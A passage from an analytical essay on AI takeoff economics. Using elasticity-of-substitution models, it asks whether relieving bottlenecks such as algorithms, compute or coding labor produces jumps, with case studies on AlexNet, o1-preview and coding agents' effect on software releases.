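Unless AI also improves the first process, overall efficiency can accelerate only while progress on the second speeds up enough to offset its shrinking share. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. If so, the first large gains would come from the work that depends least on experimental compute, and would poorly predict progress on the rest.

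### Automating most tasks

The same reasoning applies to a job made up of many tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as automation of a growing share of the tasks that produce goods and ideas. Growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks, but if tasks are complements, those that remain may hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and set σ between tasks to 0.3.

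They calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, with nothing else changing. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

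With σ at 0.3, perfectly automating 95 percent of the work less than quadruples output. Almost all of the potential gain comes from automating the last few percent.

These figures assume that people whose tasks are automated do no other work. Suppose instead that they can move to the remaining tasks, that people initially did all the work, and that every task has the same weight. When 95 percent of the tasks are automated, each remaining task gets twenty times as many people, and output rises 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. At an AI laboratory, programmers could probably move to designing experiments or checking results, but twenty times as many people choosing the research direction would mostly get in each other's way. The gain from partial automation therefore depends on which tasks remain as well as on σ.

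### A late jump or a slow release

In the table, output changes little until the last tasks are automated. How suddenly it then rises depends on how quickly those tasks are automated. With σ at 0.3, each tenfold reduction in the share of work left to people raises output 2.7-fold. If each reduction takes a decade, output would grow about 10 percent a year, but if each takes a month, it would rise almost twentyfold in three months.

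Jones and Tonetti expect economic growth to accelerate slowly. They simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more research. In one version, machines improve relative to people at the same rate as in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percent a year. Economic growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Whether people keep a few essential tasks forever makes no visible difference for 75 years.

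In the other version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and machines improve 9.5 percent a year relative to people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Income becomes infinite after about 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's full two-variable simulation, compared with 23 years in their rough one-variable approximation.

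These results depend on uncertain estimates of historical automation rates. Jones and Tonetti got the estimates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research to judge which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic. If the true rates were half as high, the estimated advantage of machines over people in American business would fall from 3.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to their paper, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. The reply suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow with investment instead of with the human population, and it questions whether φ and λ would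 keep their historical values once AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work.

Directed research is the strongest of these points. It would shorten the wait for the last tasks and make the release more sudden, even with σ at 0.3. Digital workers would help only if they could do the weak-link tasks, which is disputed. The reply concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them and gives no alternative forecast.

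The slow result is weaker evidence about AI research than about the economy. Jones and Tonetti's weak links include rewiring buildings and caring for patients with dementia, which a laboratory doesn't need to automate to find better algorithms. The tasks in AI research are fewer and more alike, and one new model might take over many of them at once. But some, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, take just as long when the researcher is an AI.

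### What current takeoff models assume

Models of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, need values for all these parameters, and their builders choose most of them by judgment. Forethought's simulation sets σ between labor and experimental compute to 1 and gives the two equal weight. It starts when 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so research labor rises 900-fold. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Its later pace depends mainly on r, which starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and declines as software approaches an assumed limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. At the median values, progress accelerates until efficiency has improved roughly 70-fold and then slows.

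Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance of fitting at least three years of recent AI progress into one year with compute held constant, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in ten. It rightly describes σ = 1 as an important assumption. If ρ were −0.2 instead of 0, the 900-fold increase in labor would already have reduced labor's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.75, φ + λε_L would then be 0.87, so research would be much faster than today but slowing from the start. If experiments became cheaper along with AI labor, the relevant sum would instead be φ + λ, or 1.35, and progress would accelerate at either value of ρ.

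The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period before full automation, so it also includes a σ between tasks. By default, ρ between coding tasks is −2, which makes σ one-third, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Human and AI labor are perfect substitutes within a task once AI can do it, and the model assigns both to the tasks where they help most. It then raises total coding labor to a power of about 0.5 to allow for crowding and combines the result with experimental compute in another CES function.

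With these settings and equal weights for all tasks, perfectly automating nine-tenths of coding would raise coding labor about 32-fold if the programmers moved to the remaining tenth. The allowance for crowding reduces this to a 5.6-fold increase, and a shortage of experimental compute would further reduce its effect on research. The AI Futures Project now forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than it did with its previous model, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before then.

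## Judging a claim that relieving one bottleneck will cause a jump

People who predict a jump usually name a bottleneck, such as a missing algorithm, a shortage of chips or too few programmers. The formulas above suggest six questions to ask about any such prediction. We can try them on three past episodes, where we know at least the outcome.

### Six questions

1. Which input binds, and how do we know? Good evidence is a case where people added some of that input alone and output rose, or added plenty of the others and it didn't. Complaints about a shortage are weaker evidence.
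2. Have the other inputs piled up in stored form? Chips, data and published ideas can wait until the bottleneck eases, but working hours can't. There should also be a reason why their owners didn't rebalance.
3. What is σ over the range that matters? Many estimates come from roughly twofold changes in the proportions of the inputs, while a claimed jump may depend on a hundredfold imbalance.
4. How fast will relief come? If the scarce input grows over five years, so will the gain.
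5. What binds next? The gain ends when the next-scarcest input takes over.
6. On what output scale is the jump claimed? It's best to choose the scale and the earlier trend before seeing the result, and then to give the jump in years of that trend.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because either of the first two answers can end the inquiry. If the input isn't a bottleneck, or nothing has accumulated behind it, more of it may still be useful, but there is no overhang to release.

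### AlexNet in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates the release of the photographs to 2009 and the first contest to 2010. The best program's error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards, cut it to 16.4 percent.

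The other teams in the 2012 ImageNet competition provide unusually good evidence about which input was the bottleneck. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that all of them still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. They had the same photographs as AlexNet's team, and anyone could buy the graphics cards, but they lacked a method that made good use of both.

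The other inputs had also built up beforehand. The photographs had been available for three years, and chip companies had been improving graphics cards for people who played computer games. Nobody had to justify leaving these inputs unused. A single contest entry then relieved the bottleneck, although a contest held once a year makes any progress look sudden.

The size of the jump depends on how we measure errors. AI Impacts used the error rate itself. It also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, because going from 50 to 49 percent is presumably easier than going from 2 to 1 percent.

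| Output scale | Error rate expected in 2012 from the earlier trend | Size of AlexNet's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.4% | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 23.6% | 4 years |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 23.8% | 6 years |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for. The earlier trend also consists of only two contests, so a small change in either result changes AlexNet's lead a lot. On the first scale, AlexNet would have been almost eight years ahead if the best program of 2011 had got 27 percent wrong instead of 25.8, and less than two years ahead if that program had got 25 percent wrong.

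AlexNet's success looks like a case of complements. Convolutional networks like AlexNet go back at least to LeNet in 1998, but for years they had neither a dataset like ImageNet nor chips as fast as the ones AlexNet used. ImageNet and fast chips also hadn't produced such a result without the right network. This suggests that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between methods and the combination of data and compute is below 1.

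The rival explanation is that AlexNet was a better method that would have beaten its competitors by a similar factor even with fewer photographs and slower chips. That would fit a Cobb-Douglas production function, with a jump but no overhang. To decide between the two explanations, we would need results for both the old methods and AlexNet, each with a small and a large stock of data and compute. The contest provides only the large-stock results. If AlexNet's lead were substantially smaller with the small stock, that would support the view that the method and the stock are complements.

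Compute is a good candidate for the next bottleneck. By the estimate quoted earlier, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, so researchers evidently found uses for much more compute than two graphics cards provide.

### Reasoning training in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI improved these long chains of reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The best ECI score rose from 130.0 in June to 135.9 with o1-preview.

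Here the scarce input was again a method. Laboratories already had its complements: capable pretrained models, chips that could run them for longer on each question, and many mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. But the main evidence that the method was scarce is that the new model did well. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet contest provides, because there was no group of competitors with the same base model and the same compute.

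A gain of 5.9 points in three months is equivalent to about 24 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before, which puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, capability rises by 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1, so if effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year.

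| Trend used for comparison | Points a year | Time the trend takes to rise 5.9 points | Lead over the trend in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | About 8 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Since April 2024 | About 15 | 5 months | 2 months |
| Implied by effective compute | 16 to 18 | 4 months | 1 month |

The last column subtracts the three months that passed between the two scores. Even measured against the old trend, the step put the frontier only half a year ahead.

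Both the old trend and the new one are imperfect baselines for o1-preview. The old trend ended some months before its release, so using it overstates the effect of reasoning training by including any acceleration that had already begun. The new trend includes later models that used the same kind of training, so using it understates the effect if reasoning training raised the growth rate.

The size of the jump also depends on the end date. The full version of o1 reached 142.3 in December, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 12.3 points in about six months. That is about a year ahead of the old trend and four months ahead of the new one. An analyst who stopped in September would have seen roughly half of the rise, and one who extrapolated from the full six months would have expected about 25 points a year.

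The step may simply reflect the timing of releases, because a record can rise only when someone releases a better model. If the underlying trend is 15 points a year and a new record comes every four or five months, the typical step is 5 to 6 points, even without a bottleneck being relieved. A reasoning model also writes longer answers, which use more compute on each question, so part of the gain may come from additional inference compute rather than better use of existing inputs.

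This episode therefore provides little evidence about σ. In the calibration above, 5.9 points correspond to about 2.5 times the effective compute, and Cobb-Douglas can fit that as easily as a form with σ below 1. A better test would apply the same reasoning training to small and large base models. If the inputs are complements, the training should be equivalent to a larger multiple of compute for the large models.

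The next bottleneck could be compute for reinforcement learning or the supply of problems that are hard enough and have checkable answers. The forecast depends on which it is, because a laboratory can buy compute but may have to invent the problems.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents, which are programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision, quickly made one kind of labor abundant. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

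Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. Research has not sped up in proportion. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. It also judged that the model was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

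An eightfold increase in coding produced less than a twofold gain, which is smaller than would be expected if coding had been the binding input and all other inputs were plentiful. Under Cobb-Douglas, this result implies that coding has an exponent below one-third. If useful code actually increased only fourfold, the exponent could be as high as just under one-half.

Some work had piled up. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Faster coding can clear a backlog of known faults, but that part of the gain ends once the backlog is gone.

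Better data on final output come from outside the AI companies. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two developers' work 21 to 30 weeks later.

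They distinguish three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unattended and return a result. Their measures of output range from lines of code, through commits (saved bundles of related changes) and pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project after review), to finished releases.

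| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9-fold |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3-fold |

With all the tools, commits rise by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. If the commit figure excludes them too, commits still rise by about 145 percent, so most of the gap remains.

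Selection could bias the results, since people may adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI. The paid version of GitHub had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 percent. Both estimates were far smaller than the 109 percent for supervised agents.

### The case for a low σ in software

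Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor G and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[θG^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ).

Here θ is the elasticity of a stage's output with respect to the output of the stage before it. The best fit to the autocomplete data has θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. With these values, a 3.28-fold increase in code raises the number of files changed 1.55-fold, close to the measured 1.51-fold. After four more stages, the gain in releases is 9 percent, compared with the measured 10 percent.

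These values imply that even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, which is above that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute such excesses to help at later stages, for example when an agent summarizes changes for a reviewer. That is plausible, but a σ above 0.25 would also produce the excess.

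The fit used only the autocomplete estimates, assumed the same σ and θ at every stage, and held human effort fixed at the later stages. The paper calls the result suggestive, and it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence than that. It also concerns human effort and code in ordinary software, not research labor and experimental compute.

A small input share would look much the same as a low σ. We can model software production as a single CES function in which coding rises 2.8-fold, releases rise 1.3-fold and everything else stays fixed. With the right initial weight for coding, every σ in the next table fits both increases exactly.

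| σ | Initial weight of coding | Gain in releases so far | Gain if coding rises another tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 1.3-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.3-fold | 1.53-fold |
| 1 | 25% | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Infinite | 17% | 1.3-fold | 5.5-fold |

The headline result is compatible with both a severe bottleneck and perfect substitution. Knowing what share of the cost of software went to coding before these tools existed would help narrow this down, but that number is missing. If it was a quarter, Cobb-Douglas would fit the result, and if it was more than half, σ would have to be low. The data from the separate stages somewhat favor a low σ, but mainly because the model uses the same θ for every stage. If code had a small share in the first stage and a larger one later, Cobb-Douglas could produce most of the same pattern.

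A delay would also keep the measured effect small. Code written today may reach users months later, and Demirer and colleagues find that the effect on releases builds gradually, while the effect on commits is immediate. Their last measurement is 30 weeks after adoption. If releases kept rising after that while commits stayed flat, delay rather than a bottleneck would explain at least part of the small effect.

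### When agents run out of easy improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a rival explanation that has no bottleneck between inputs. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, while an agent picks the low ones quickly and can't reach the rest. If λ is the share within the agent's reach, the share of apples left is

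λe^(−h−a) + (1−λ)e^(−h),

where h and a stand for human and agent effort, each multiplied by its speed. With λ at 0.4 (an invented value) and no human effort, even unlimited agents leave 60 percent of the apples on the tree. Each new generation of agents can reach higher, so progress comes in bursts.

The speed contest for training NanoGPT has produced improvements of both kinds. Muon, a human contribution, cut training time by 21 percent and has since spread to much larger models. Two improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent by using faster library calls and combining operations on the chip. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 contributed between a week and a month of professional work on such problems (their note gives both figures), and running the agent twice doesn't double that contribution.

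From a distance, this looks like a low σ. More agents help at first and then hardly at all. But the cure is different. If labor and compute are complements, extra compute makes the idle agents productive again. In the apple-picking model, only a more capable agent helps, and extra human effort actually lowers the return to agents because people pick some of the low apples too. (Cunningham and Shetty note that human discoveries may also create new opportunities for agents, which their simple model leaves out.)

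A laboratory could test such a claim cheaply. It could split agents whose progress has stalled into two groups, give one more compute for experiments and the other a better model, and see which group starts making progress again.

The next bottleneck will probably differ between laboratories and other software companies. Anthropic expects human review to become the limit if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It already uses an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's own retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model five months earlier. Because the test included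 only researchers' mistakes and another copy of Claude judged the answers, the result doesn't show that the model generally has better judgment than researchers.

### Mistaking growth for a release

Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose more than tenfold in 15 months. An input can grow this quickly even when no other inputs were sitting unused, so the increase alone doesn't show that slack was released. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of output with respect to that input. If the elasticity is 0.01, a hundredfold increase in the input raises output by less than 5 percent.

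To judge such a claim, one can estimate the gain that ordinary growth would have produced, using the growth formula given earlier with the elasticities from before the event. Only the gain beyond that estimate might come from relieving the bottleneck. In the calibration used above, physical training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year raises the ECI by about 10 points a year. At that rate, compute growth alone would produce a gain as large as o1-preview's in about seven months.

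By this test, coding agents have so far shown the opposite of a release. The input has grown enormously and output much less, and the estimated strength of the feedback loop inside laboratories remains below the 15 percent threshold. The stock may now be building up as unreviewed code and untried ideas. If so, the jump would come when review or experimental compute becomes plentiful, provided the code and ideas are still useful by then.

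### Drawing σ from a single episode

We can't identify σ from a jump alone, even a clear one. If easing a bottleneck raises output tenfold in the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 units of labor, one unit of compute and equal weights, compute could have increased tenfold under Leontief, elevenfold with σ at 0.5, or a hundredfold under Cobb-Douglas. We can check how much compute increased, but when the scarce input is an algorithm, as in 2012 and 2024, we usually can't check how much it improved, because we measure that improvement by the same jump we want to explain.

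A second episode helps if the bottleneck is relieved in a similar way but the stock of other inputs is different. Scaling experiments can set up this comparison deliberately, so the results for transformers and LSTMs are better evidence about σ than AlexNet is.

### Cases where relief changed little

Anyone who judges from famous breakthroughs such as AlexNet will overestimate how often relieving a bottleneck causes a jump, because people tend to forget shortages that ended without consequences. A fairer sample would include large increases in an input whether or not a jump followed.

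In several documented cases, coding tools had little effect on software releases. Developers who adopted OpenAI's Codex as a supervised agent changed almost nine times as many lines of code and made nearly twice as many commits, but their releases rose by only 0.2 percent. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. For GitHub's own supervised agent, the estimated rise is 1.3 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain. Claude Code's users released 29 percent more, which may reflect the tool or the people who chose it. An analyst who looked at only one of the three products could reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it was.

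Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is poor evidence about current agents, but it belongs in the sample.

The same pattern appears further along the chain, in app stores. Before coding agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Over 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either.

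Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps weren't very good or people had no more time and attention for new apps than before. If the second explanation is right, the next binding input was people's time and attention. No production function for software includes that input, so a forecast based on programmers, chips and code would have missed it.
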